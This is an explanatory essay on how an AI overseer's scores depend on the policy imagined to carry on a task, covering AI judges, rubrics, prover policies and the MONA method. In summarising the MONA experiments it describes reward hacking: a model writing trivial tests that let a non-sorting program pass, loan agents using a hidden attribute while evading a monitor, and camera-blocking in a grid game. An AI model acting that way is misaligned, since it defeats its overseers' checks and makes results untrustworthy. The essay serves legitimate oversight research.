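# Grounding an AI Overseer's Evaluations in Trusted Actions

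## What does it mean to judge an AI by a weak policy?

During training, a person or another AI system, called the overseer, scores what an AI system does, and the training procedure makes highly rated behaviour more likely. The overseer may also decide what the system is allowed to do after training. The overseer needs a standard for what a good action looks like or leads to. That standard often comes from an agent of modest ability, commonly the overseer itself, and the scores then reflect both the action and that agent's limits.

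"Grounding evaluations in trusted actions" describes a family of remedies, but it is not an established term. Work on it is spread across reinforcement learning theory (the mathematics of learning from rewards), experiments on language models that grade other language models, work on training rewards built from written criteria, and research on how senior doctors rate junior ones. People in these fields rarely cite one another, so much of the connection between them rests on analogy.

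### A manager and an expert

A manager who can program a little asks an expert programmer to find out why a web shop's checkout page has become slow. The expert spends his first day writing a small tool that records every request the page sends to the database. The manager has to rate that day's work out of ten before anyone knows whether the tool will help find the cause.

The expert is the agent, and building the tool is his action. His policy is what he would do in every possible situation, including those that never occur. A language model's policy is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x, written as π(y|x) in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026). A weak policy is less competent than the policy being evaluated, or less competent than the task requires.

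The manager is the overseer. Her rating becomes a reward once a training procedure tries to increase it. Because she gives the rating before seeing any results, it is the kind of reward that *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls approval.

A language model in the manager's role is an AI judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats: the judge scores a single response, picks the better of two, or grades a response against a reference answer. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes the typical setting as strong models comparing or scoring weaker models' output, whereas in the office case the judge is the weaker party.

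The manager may also have a rubric, a list of scoring criteria. Shan and Shao describe turning a rubric into a reward by scoring the response on each criterion, multiplying each score by that criterion's weight, and adding the results.

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

Suppose her rubric has two lines, "the page is faster afterwards" with weight 0.6 and "colleagues can follow the change" with weight 0.4. The recording tool scores 0 on speed and 9 on clarity, so the expert's first day scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. Neither line gives credit for finding a cause.

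The meaning of "rubric" varies a little, and *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) counts the official answer as part of it. The criteria and the answer are worth separating, because an overseer can have sensible criteria and a wrong answer key.

### Four ways in

A weak policy can enter the manager's rating by four routes, and two of them do not require a weak manager.

The overseer may judge the day's work by imagining how she would continue from it. She cannot read the log the recording tool produces, so she could do little with it and gives the day a 3. Buying a bigger server would have earned an 8, because she knows how to finish that job. This method scores steps too low when they take skill to follow up, and too high when they take little. Farquhar and colleagues include it among their ways of constructing approval, describing an overseer that predicts how it would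 complete the task and approves of actions that would help it do so. They value the method for safety, since such an overseer does not knowingly reward a plan it could not use, but they think it is probably too conservative, because evaluating a plan is easier than producing and executing one. Some actions are hard even to evaluate. In the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the grandmaster Lee Sedol, top players at first took the program's Move 37 for a blunder, and understood how good it was only after the game.

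The manager may instead grade against her own answer, without imagining any future. A week later the expert reports that two database jobs keep blocking each other. She had already concluded that the server was too small, so she marks him wrong and gives full marks to a junior who blames the server. An AI judge with no reference answer does much the same when it solves the problem itself and then checks whether the response agrees, so a response that shares the judge's mistake scores well.

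Or the manager may have spent the morning reading interns' bug reports. The expert's note is routine for him, but it looks superb next to theirs, so she gives it a 9. She would have given it a 7 after a morning of reading other experts' notes. This is a contrast effect, in which a score shifts away from the quality of other work the evaluator has seen. She could make this error even if she were the best programmer in the building, because the weak policy is the interns', not hers.

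The last way a weak policy can affect an evaluation is through the criteria. Suppose she compiled her checklist last year from the interns' most common mistakes: does the program run, does it have comments, did the author test it? Experts meet every criterion, so she cannot use it to tell a good solution from an outstanding one. The checklist can also penalise skill if it contains a rule that helped beginners avoid mistakes, such as "change one file at a time". The same thing can happen in AI training, because developers often draw criteria from a model's own output. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes one earlier method that finds new criteria by comparing pairs of the current model's responses. Such criteria reflect what separated better responses from worse ones at the time of the comparison. Developers can keep updating them as the model improves, though Shan and Shao warn that when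 rubric and policy change together, each can reinforce the other's errors.

A remedy for one route may do nothing for another. Telling the manager the true cause of the slowdown corrects how she marks diagnoses. On day one, though, it would not have shown her why a recording tool was useful unless she could also work out how the tool led to the cause. It also doesn't change the effect of the interns' reports.

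### What makes an action trusted

The remedy replaces the weak policy with a trusted action or answer, meaning one whose quality someone has established independently of the evaluator who will use it. Examples are an expert's demonstration that other experts have vetted, a checked answer to a problem, or a recorded performance whose mark a panel has agreed. An evaluator uses such an example as an anchor when she sets the scale by it or compares other work with it. Independence matters more than the prestige of the source. If the manager declares her favorite solution the model answer, she is again grading against her own opinion.

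The vocabulary is unsettled. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a related term, "baseline action", for the default an agent falls back on when its overseers' signals call for caution. That default can be doing nothing. Doing nothing about a slow checkout page may be safe for a week, but it is not an example of good programming.

Trust in the ordinary sense has two parts, competence and good intent, and someone can easily have one without the other. Theories of trust between people keep the two separate. In the model in *Mindfulness, Trust, and Leader Effectiveness*, one person's trust in another depends on perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, and only ability is about skill. Medical educators make a similar distinction. *When to trust our learners?*, an article on how clinical teachers decide what to let trainees do, uses the categories of ability, humility,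 integrity, reliability and adequate exposure.

Each part needs different evidence. If the expert's repair passes every test and the page stays fast for a month, that is evidence of competence, as is a record of success on problems whose answers were already known. Both are poor evidence of intent, because a programmer who fixed the page and also left himself a hidden account would pass the same tests. To judge intent, the manager has to look at whether the expert behaves the same way when he expects no check, whether his stated reasons match what he did, whether he reports his own mistakes, and what he stands to gain. Good evidence of intent still doesn't show that the repair works, since plenty of honest people write bad code. Reliability involves both competence and intent, because erratic work may come from uneven skill or from trying only when watched.

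How much an agent's intent matters depends on what the overseer is deciding to trust. If it is a single finished action, the overseer can examine what the action does, and intent matters only for whatever the review didn't cover. Intent matters more when the overseer is deciding whether to let the agent keep acting, because nobody has seen those future actions yet. It also matters more when the overseer is weak, because a weak overseer's review misses more. Intent therefore matters most when the agent is more capable than the overseer, which is also when the overseer is least able to check it.

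### Bias, noise and drift

An evaluator can make different kinds of errors that need different fixes. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise* (McKinsey Quarterly), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman defines bias as the average error in a set of judgements and noise as the variability of those errors. Calibration drift is a change over time in what a given score means, with no change in the work. Suppose a panel has agreed that a piece of work deserves a 7, and three evaluators each score it once a quarter for a year.

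| Fault | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −2 |
| Noise | 4 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Calibration drift | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | +0.75 |

The noisy evaluator's scores are right on average, but each individual score is inaccurate. Kahneman says in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that noise is a statistical phenomenon, which you cannot identify in any particular judgement.

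Averaging scores reduces noise but not bias. The mean squared error of a set of scores equals the square of the bias plus the variance, which comes to 4 for the biased evaluator and 6.5 for the noisy one. Averaging four independent scores lowers the noisy evaluator's expected squared error to about 1.6 but leaves the biased evaluator's at 4. The same arithmetic applies to AI judges, where averaging is tempting because running the model again is cheap. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a paper on essay scoring by large language models, states that "replication sharpens a biased number". Finding the bias requires having the judge score work whose quality someone else has already established.

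An evaluator's drift is visible only when its scores are in date order. If scores of 7, 7, 8 and 9 are shuffled, they look like the work of a slightly lenient, slightly noisy evaluator. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) points out that companies treat an AI judge as a fixed yardstick, although its provider can change the model or its instructions without notice. A falling score may therefore mean worse work or a harsher judge. To tell these apart, Li keeps a fixed set of items with human labels and has the current judge re-score them at intervals. New work cannot affect those old items, so any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels comes from the judge. The check does not test whether the labels were right to begin with.

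A changed judge need not simply be harsher or softer. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, model version v of a judge like this:

sᵥ(x) = gᵥ(wᵥ · z(x) + bᵥ)

Here z(x) is the judge's impressions of the work on each criterion, w is the weight it puts on each, b is its general leniency or severity, and g converts the total into a mark. For example, the old judge might have marked three pieces of work 4, 6 and 8.

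- If only b changes, the new marks might be 5, 7 and 9, and subtracting one repairs them.
- If the weights change, they might be 7, 5 and 8. The first piece has overtaken the second, no adding or stretching brings the old order back, and someone has to score the work again.
- If g goes flat, all three get a 7. There is nothing left to correct, and Zhang and Yang's advice is to withhold the judge.

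A weak policy in the standard mostly produces bias, but the size of the bias varies from step to step. The manager who imagines carrying on from each step may rate an ordinary one correctly and an expert one four points too low. Adding two points to every score would make both wrong, and asking her again would get the same answer. The error caused by contrast with weak work is harder to classify. If the interns' reports reach her in random order, it looks like noise. If she always reads them first, it is a steady bias. If the interns improve over the year, the same expert note scores lower each quarter, which looks like drift.

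The work has changed, but the outgrown checklist has not drifted, because it still gives identical work the same mark every year. Rewriting the checklist to suit the newer work does change what a mark means, since last year's 9 may be this year's 6. An overseer who wants both harder criteria and comparable scores therefore has to re-mark some old work under the new list.

### Why look at doctors?

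Medical training is informative because senior doctors rate juniors while also acting as the safety net for the juniors' patients and deciding when to stop watching. ACGME, the body that accredits postgraduate medical training in the United States, calls "graded authority and responsibility" a core tenet of that training. Granting independence in steps is generally called graded autonomy, and a keynote by the medical educator Olle ten Cate, on the website of the Swiss medical association FMH, divides it into five levels, from being present without permission to act up to supervising others. *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine* notes that unsupervised care too early puts patients at risk, while too little autonomy holds up the trainee's learning. Some rating scales measure the trainee by how much the supervisor had to do. *A collective case study of supervision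 and competence judgments* gives examples ranging from "I had to perform the procedure" to "I didn't need to be there". The comparison with AI is looser here because a trainee is usually weaker than the supervisor. A senior doctor who imagines taking over is therefore imagining a stronger policy than the one under review, and can usually step in and finish the job. An AI may be stronger than its overseer, who may then be unable to rescue a task that goes wrong. In that case, "I didn't need to be there" could mean that the AI did well or that the overseer failed to notice its mistakes. Research on doctors therefore bears more directly on how evaluators compare pieces of work and grant independence than on what happens when the overseer is less able than the AI.

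## If an action is scored by what it leads to, who is imagined carrying on?

The manager gave the expert's recording tool a 3 because she pictured herself using it. Had she pictured him using it, she might have given it a 9, and the tool would have been exactly the same. Any score for an unfinished job depends on who will finish it, and reinforcement learning has a notation that makes this explicit. Let μ (the Greek letter mu) be the policy that the overseer assumes will carry on. Counting success as 1 and failure as 0:

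- The value V^μ(s) is the chance of success from situation s if μ acts from there to the end.
- The action value Q^μ(s, a) is the chance of success if the agent takes action a in situation s and μ does everything after that.
- The advantage A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s) is the difference the action makes, compared with leaving situation s to μ.

For tasks with partial credit, read "expected total reward" for "chance of success".

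Developers of language models often estimate these quantities by sampling. To score one step in the solution of a maths problem, they have a model finish the solution from that step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. They then train another model, called a process reward model, to predict the counts. *SCAN* (2025), a paper on errors in such labels, points out that the counts measure the finishing model's chance of reaching the right answer, not whether the step is correct. A correct step scores badly if the finishing model makes mistakes afterwards. Conversely, *GenPRM* (2025) reports that many steps with scores above zero are wrong.

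### Two routes

Suppose the web shop has to move its orders to a new database over a weekend. Route A is to close the shop and copy everything at once. This is simple, but the copying may overrun, and skill does little to prevent that. Route B is to copy in the background while the shop stays open. This can't overrun, but it can corrupt orders in many ways. The chances of success depend on who does the work once a route is chosen.

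| Who carries on | Route A | Route B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager (weak overseer) | 0.60 | 0.20 | A |
| Expert | 0.70 | 0.95 | B |
| Capable agent | 0.65 | 0.80 | B |
| Novice agent | 0.50 | 0.30 | A |

If the manager scores the choice by her own prospects, she teaches the capable agent to take route A, where it succeeds 65% of the time instead of the 80% it could achieve on route B. Using the expert's standard fixes this but leads the novice to take route B, where it succeeds 30% of the time instead of 50%. Switching from action values to advantages makes no difference, because it subtracts the same number from both routes' scores.

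So a stronger μ isn't automatically better. For a single choice, μ only needs to rank the options as the agent's own continuation would. There is still a reason to show the novice route B, since an agent that never tries it will never get good at it. Whether that is worth some ruined weekends depends on whether the novice can learn.

Researchers in imitation learning, where a learner studies an expert's behaviour, faced this problem well before it arose with language models. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) proposed a method called AggreVaTe. The learner performs the task up to a random moment and tries some action, and then the expert takes over and finishes. The action's score is the cost of the rest of the task, known as the expert's cost-to-go. This is an action value with the sign flipped and the expert as μ.

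AggreVaTe guarantees that, with enough rounds, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T·ε, where T is the number of decisions and ε is the average extra cost per decision, by the expert's reckoning, of the best policy the learner is capable of. The learner may even outperform the expert, since *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) describes AggreVaTe as roughly one step of improvement from the expert. But if the learner cannot come close to the expert, ε is large and the guarantee is weak.

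Ross and Bagnell themselves give an example of this failure. A driver can reach the goal by a short, narrow road with cliffs on both sides or by a longer, safe one. The expert takes the narrow road and drives it well. A learner that can drive the safe road but can't stay on the narrow one still learns to head for the narrow one, because each action is scored as if the expert will drive from there. For cases where no policy available to the learner is as good as the expert, they suggest a variant that swaps the roles, in which the expert supplies the situations and the learner carries on from them.

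In *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) tried a compromise called LOLS, in which a coin toss after each trial action decides whether the expert or the learner finishes. One test was sentence parsing, in which the program links each word to the word it depends on. They used an optimal expert, a mediocre one that acted well only when the right move was obvious, and a bad one that picked any legal move. The table gives the percentage of words that the trained parser linked correctly.

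| Expert | Expert always finishes | Coin toss | Learner always finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Mediocre | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

Here, the coin toss lowered the score by 0.2 points when the expert was optimal and raised it by 13.6 when the expert was bad. The loss was larger, at 1.5 points, in a test on labelling parts of speech where the expert was again optimal. Oddly, tossing a coin with a bad expert also beat leaving everything to the learner. The extra variety in the trial runs may have helped, but the paper doesn't establish this.

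Mixing continuations reduces the influence of an unsuitable one but doesn't remove it. In the database example, with an even mix of expert and novice, route A scores 0.60 and route B scores 0.625, so the novice still takes the wrong route. With an even mix of manager and capable agent, route A scores 0.625 and route B scores 0.50, so the capable agent still takes route A.

### One step or the whole job

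All of this assumes that the agent considers only the score for its next action. That assumption no longer holds if training adds up the scores over the whole job and the agent learns to maximise the total.

Take the simple case where each action leads to one definite new situation and the only reward comes at the end. The advantage of an action is then the value of the next situation minus the value of the current one, V^μ(s₂) − V^μ(s₁) for the first action, V^μ(s₃) − V^μ(s₂) for the second, and so on. In the sum, every value in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and they cancel:

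A^μ(s₁, a₁) + A^μ(s₂, a₂) + … + A^μ(s_T, a_T) = R − V^μ(s₁)

R is the actual result, 1 or 0. This is a telescoping sum. When chance affects what an action leads to, the equation holds on average. On the right side, μ appears only in V^μ(s₁), the value of the starting point. That number is fixed before the agent acts, so it cannot affect which policy comes out best.

When the manager is μ and the capable agent does the work, the starting value is 0.60, because the manager herself would choose route A.

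| Route | Score for the choice | Average total for the rest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 − 0.60 = 0 | 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40 | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20 |

The manager marks route B down by 0.40 at the start. But each time the agent gets through a difficulty that would have stopped her, it does better than she expected, and these gains add up to more than the penalty. Route B finishes 0.15 ahead, which equals the difference between the agent's own figures, 0.80 and 0.65. When the expert scores the novice, the novice gets −0.45 for route A and −0.65 for route B, so it correctly prefers A.

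An agent that learns one step at a time never receives the rewards from later surprises, so it compares 0 with −0.40 and takes route A. The MONA method of Farquhar and colleagues trains agents this way for safety, so the future the overseer imagines limits what those agents learn.

An agent can also be trained to look more than one step ahead without considering the whole task. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) analyses how the loss depends on the number of steps. It assumes that the scores rest on an estimate of value that is off by ε from the value under the best possible policy, and that a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later outcomes count for less. For one-step training, the paper constructs a task where the loss is at least on the order of ε·γ/(1 − γ). If the agent instead optimises over k steps at a time, the loss is at most on the order of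 ε·γᵏ/(1 − γᵏ). With γ = 0.9, and ignoring constant factors, these bounds are 9ε for one step, 1.4ε for five and 0.14ε for twenty. However, a longer horizon makes the learning problem harder.

If the estimate is perfect, one step is enough. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly shows that the bias from using a rough guess in place of long-term values vanishes when the guess equals the value under the best policy. Sun and colleagues assume that the learner can represent a policy that makes the right choice in every situation. Neither the novice nor the driver who falls off the narrow road can do this, so the result doesn't contradict the example in which a near-perfect expert misled the novice.

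The cancellation leaves R, the real result, so somebody must be able to tell whether the job succeeded. If the manager cannot recognise a corrupted database, the sum telescopes to her opinion of the final state, and a longer horizon only gives the agent more chances to make that opinion favourable.

### Adding up the wrong quantity

Action values do not cancel when summed. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows this with a two-decision task. The agent first goes left or right, then takes a good or bad action. On the left, the good action earns 1 and the bad one 0. On the right, they earn 2/3 and 1/2, respectively. The policy μ goes left and would choose the bad action on either side.

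| Path | Actual reward | Summed action values | Summed advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then the good action | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right, then the good action | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent that maximises summed action values goes right and ends up 1/3 short of the best reward, because the sum double counts. Going right immediately earns 1/2 for the reward that μ would later collect there, and the second action then earns its full 2/3 as well. The advantage of the second action is only 1/6, its improvement over what μ would have got. One-step training would fail even with advantages, since 1/2 for going right beats 0 for going left.

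Double counting also rewards padding. An agent in a promising position gets a high action value each time it restates the problem, whereas a step that changes nothing has zero advantage.

Jia and colleagues turn the cancellation into a theorem about training. Take any policy μ, good or bad, fit a reward model to its advantages, and train an agent to maximise the predicted total. The agent's expected reward then falls short of the best possible by at most

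2H·√(C·ε) + δ

Here H is the number of steps, ε is the mean squared error of the predicted advantages, and δ is how far training fell short of maximising the predicted total. C describes coverage, and is the largest ratio of how often any policy might take a step to how often that step appears in the data on which ε is measured. If some policy could take a step a hundred times as often as it appears in the data, √C is at least 10. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows how each action changes the situation. This is true of a written solution, where a step just adds text, but much less so of a live database.

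These conditions require somebody to know μ's prospects accurately, but they don't require μ to be competent. A manager who is bad at databases would work as μ, as long as she knows exactly how bad she is. The coverage condition may be the hardest to meet in practice, because an agent in training tends to drift towards whatever the reward model scores too highly, including steps that nobody thought to check.

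If every μ leads to the same best policy, the reason to use μ must be its effect on how quickly and reliably training gets there. Jia and colleagues argue more generally that, under standard coverage assumptions, learning from final results alone needs at most moderately more data than learning from step-by-step rewards, so they attribute any gap seen in practice to the training algorithms.

### A weak prover for a stronger agent

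In October 2024, when step rewards generated without human labels had so far added only 1–2% over rewards for final answers, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed choosing μ deliberately for this purpose. They call it the prover policy. In their method each step earns

Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a)

where π is the agent itself, μ is the prover, and α sets how much the prover counts. The Q^π part comes from whether the agent's own solutions reach the right answer. The A^μ part measures progress, meaning how much the step changes the prover's chance of success.

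Using the agent as its own prover adds nothing, because ordinary reinforcement learning already computes the agent's own advantages. The strongest prover available is also a poor choice. Suppose the expert programmer takes over a half-finished diagnosis. He will find the fault whether the notes he inherits are excellent or useless, so his success doesn't show whether the notes were good. A complete beginner will fail either way. The most informative person to hand the job to is a junior who succeeds with good notes and fails with bad ones, even if someone far better than him wrote the notes.

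Setlur and colleagues express this as a lower bound on how much the agent improves in one update. The bound rises with the variance of A^μ across the actions the agent might take, so a useful prover must distinguish those actions. It also rises with the agreement between A^μ and the agent's own advantages, because a prover that separates the actions sharply but ranks them backwards does harm. Neither quantity depends directly on how good the prover is.

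They make suitable provers simply by giving the agent several attempts and keeping the best. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the best of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. On a hard problem, where a good step raises p from 0.05 to 0.10, a best-of-four prover's chance of success rises from 0.19 to 0.34, about three times the agent's own gain. On an easier problem, where a good step raises p from 0.4 to 0.6, a best-of-32 prover is almost certain to succeed both before and after the step, so its success rate barely changes.

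A toy experiment supports this. The agent had to produce a text containing a hidden sequence, and the experimenters could adjust the prover's skill. The agent started at 5 on the same skill scale. Provers set between 8 and 15 sped up learning, while for provers outside that range the advantages were close to zero in most situations.

The main experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on competition-style maths problems. When the step scores guided a search through solutions, accuracy was over 8% higher than when a verifier picked the best of several complete solutions, and the search used 1.5 to 5 times less computation. Using the scores as training rewards raised accuracy by over 6% compared with rewarding final answers alone, and made training five to six times as sample-efficient. In search, the 9-billion model was a better prover for the 27-billion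 model than the 27-billion model itself. In training, the 2-billion model was the best prover tried for both the 2- and 9-billion agents, though they outgrew it within a few updates.

This is only limited support for weak overseers, because an answer key determined what counted as success and the weak prover only helped to locate the steps that mattered. The formula also uses A^μ to credit each step only with its own progress, not with the progress that follows from it. This part is therefore one-step training without the protection of the telescoping sum, and Q^π is its only safeguard.

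In the database example, a misaligned prover does no harm as long as its weight, α, is small enough for the agent's own results to outweigh it. For the capable agent, route B leads by 0.15 on Q^π but, with the manager as prover, trails by 0.40 on A^μ, so the total favours B, the right route, only while α is below 0.375. For the novice with the expert as prover, the limit is 0.8.

### When the agent never succeeds

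On a problem that the agent has never solved, Q^π is zero everywhere, so it cannot outweigh any other term in the score. Developers also want step rewards most on these problems, because rewards for final answers give the agent nothing to learn from.

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested progress rewards there. Their task was to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes each, given a list of the connections. Neither their agent, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, nor a prover built from the same model ever succeeded, so every advantage was zero. They then trained better provers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the networks. These gave non-zero advantages about 50% and 60% of the time, but the agent still learned nothing useful, and its answers often decayed into repeated characters or words.

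Prakash and Buvanesh believe that the provers were poorly aligned with the agent. That would fit the arithmetic above, because when Q^π is zero, only the prover's ranking is left. But they did not measure the alignment, and the provers may also have been too strong. They used the best of four attempts from each prover, and on a network that a model solves 65% of the time, the best of four succeeds about 98% of the time. The test was narrow, with one small model, one task and a reimplementation of the method, since no official code was available. The same implementation of progress rewards worked on a smaller network that the agent could initially solve about 20% of the time.

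A more recent experiment on maths problems also gives reason for caution. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) used step scores only on problems where all of the agent's sampled attempts had failed, and rewarded each step by its own score, without adding the scores of later steps. The paper compares several process reward models across six benchmarks. Training with one of them left the agent worse on average than before, and training with three others gave worse results than training on final answers alone. Only the paper's own method brought a substantial gain.

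Prakash and Buvanesh succeeded when they changed the tasks instead of the rewards. They mixed in an equal number of smaller networks, with five branches of five nodes, and trained on final answers only. The agent learned to solve the smaller networks first and then the large ones. The easier tasks had to resemble the hard one in the right way, because some taught habits that failed on the large networks. With only two branches to search, the agent learned to try two and then guess, and with branches only two nodes long, it learned to look the answer up in the list. Mixing all the sizes together also worked, so the developer doesn't have to guess the right difficulty in advance.

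## Should the overseer predict the continuation or run it?

Once the overseer has decided who continues after an action, she can either predict how well the continuation would go or have it run and look at the result. Most of the methods in the last section run the continuation and count the successes. But an agent can learn to influence whatever comes after its action, and a score based on results rewards it for doing so, even if the overseer would have objected to the influence.

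The MONA method (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) of Farquhar and colleagues responds to this concern. The training is short-sighted because it adjusts each action using only that action's own score. The overseer provides the foresight by including in that score how useful she expects the action to be later.

### How MONA works

In one of the paper's experiments, a language model received a programming task, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote the program. A second model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole task. The program's score depended on how many of the tests it passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises the sum of the two scores, the first model learned to write tests that a useless program could pass. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order,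 and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged.

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want. This case is multi-step reward hacking because it takes at least two steps that achieve nothing alone. A program that doesn't sort would fail proper tests, and easy tests don't help the agent until it writes a program that exploits them.

MONA can use the same scores, but it never passes later ones back to earlier actions:

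1. The agent takes an action a in situation s.
2. The overseer gives an immediate reward, r^I, for anything the action has already achieved, and approval, r^A, for how much she expects it to help with the rest of the task.
3. Training adjusts the agent's choice in that situation using r^I + r^A and nothing else.
4. The task continues, and later actions receive scores of their own.

The two objectives differ in one term:

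Ordinary training: maximise r(s, a) + expected sum of all later rewards

MONA: maximise r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

In the coding experiment, the score for the tests served as the approval for them. The agent no longer gained anything by writing easy tests, because the program's score did not affect how it learned to write tests. On the sorting task, the MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across the experiment, it collected less reward in training than the ordinary agent, but its programs did better on tests that were not used in training.

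Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. When a MONA agent chooses an action, its training gives it an incentive to influence the current situation, reward and approval, but no later situation or reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them.

The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the action in front of her. It can also cheat within a single step, for instance by writing a program that just lists the expected output of each test. If one step covers a whole weekend's database work, the agent can prepare and complete a hack inside it, so Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. They also do not guarantee that the agent will avoid multi-step hacks. An action that looks good on its own may happen to be the first half of such a hack, and the agent may have acquired goals elsewhere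 in its training that lead it to complete the second half.

### Six ways to build approval

The method does not specify where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct it, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The table applies them to the expert's recording tool.

| How the manager arrives at her approval | Who carries on | Predicted or run? |
|---|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the repair with the tool | Manager | Predicted |
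| She predicts how useful the tool will be to the expert | Expert | Predicted |
| She has a better forecaster make either prediction | Either | Predicted |
| She finishes the repair herself, in an accurate copy of the shop or the real one | Manager | Run |
| The expert finishes the repair in a copy of the shop | Expert | Run |
| The expert finishes it in the real shop, and she works out the score that ordinary training would give | Expert | Run |

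The first construction, which gave the tool a score of 3, is among the safest because the expert gains nothing by preparing a trick that only he could complete. It is also the most restrictive for the same reason. Under one-step training, later success does not make up for that score.

Farquhar and colleagues expect that the second construction will often be the right one, and they used it in their main experiments. The manager assumes that the expert will carry on, but doesn't watch what he does. She no longer has to be able to read the tool's log, only to see why a record of slow requests would narrow down the fault. She still approves only actions whose use she can understand. This construction also suits a one-step learner better, because the imagined continuation is now the agent's own. However, she has to estimate how well someone more skilled than she is will do.

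Asking a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on the result, lets the agent use a wider range of strategies. However, the manager then has to worry about what the forecasters are predicting. If traders notice that the agent has found a way to cheat, they will correctly forecast a high score, and the manager will approve the action based on that forecast, unknowingly rewarding the cheating.

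If she finishes the job herself, the agent gains nothing from hacks that she is very unlikely to complete. But it can gain from hacks she might complete without realising, so it has a reason to nudge her towards those. If the expert finishes the job in a perfect copy of the shop, the incentives are close to those of ordinary training. An imperfect copy is slightly safer, because the agent has no incentive to exploit features of the real shop that the copy lacks. The last construction is ordinary reinforcement learning and has no safety benefit.

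### Running a policy is not asking its opinion

The paper tests the boundary between predicting and running with simulated loan applications. A language model first summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. It was not supposed to use the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at it. In the rigged data, nationality always predicted the "right" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

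Agents given ordinary training scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on an application, these agents' performance dropped sharply, which showed that they were using nationality. MONA agents scored about 0.4, and the change made little difference to their performance.

The experimenters then changed how the MONA agent received approval for its summary, a variant they call grounded approval. They stopped rating the summary and instead gave it to a frozen policy, a model that training did not change, which made the loan decision. The score for that decision became the approval. Reward hacking returned, even though the agent still learned one step at a time and could not coordinate across steps. The agent learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen policy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

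A rater who reads a summary can reward only the qualities she notices and values. Running the frozen policy on the summary measures everything the summary causes the policy to do, including reactions that nobody would have endorsed, without asking the policy to judge whether the summary is good. Similarly, a customer may buy a product because of a brochure that she would not call honest.

This failure happened because the agent could steer the frozen policy and the score for the final decision rewarded the use of nationality. If the score had given nationality no credit, the agent would have gained nothing by steering the policy this way. Running a continuation is therefore less worrying on a maths problem with a checked answer than on a task where the measure of success is doubtful. MONA still rules out step rewards that developers derive from sampled results, because it is meant for cases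 where nobody can be sure that the measure is sound.

### How accurate does approval have to be?

The coding and loan experiments had only two steps each. For longer tasks, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a small game on a grid, usually four squares by four. The agent has up to 50 moves to push a box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent gets 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designer wants one box in the hole, but an agent can score more by pushing one box in front of the camera and then pushing both into the hole.

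The experimenters first computed a policy that plays the game as intended. For approval, they used the value of each situation under that policy, plus random errors that averaged zero. This amounts to having a trusted policy take over after each move. Because that policy would never push in a second box, blocking the camera gains nothing when it takes over. The loan agent's frozen policy did not provide this protection.

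They also varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps of reward that the agent takes into account. MONA proper has a horizon of one.

With exact approval, a horizon of one step was enough for the intended behaviour, and longer horizons made camera-blocking more likely. As errors in the approval grew, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, some horizon gave strong performance with no hacking. The amount of error MONA could tolerate therefore depended on the horizon, which had to be long enough to make up for poor approval but too short for the agent to discover the hack. The last section gave a reason to lengthen the horizon when an estimate of value is poor, but here a longer horizon can also let the agent find a way to cheat.

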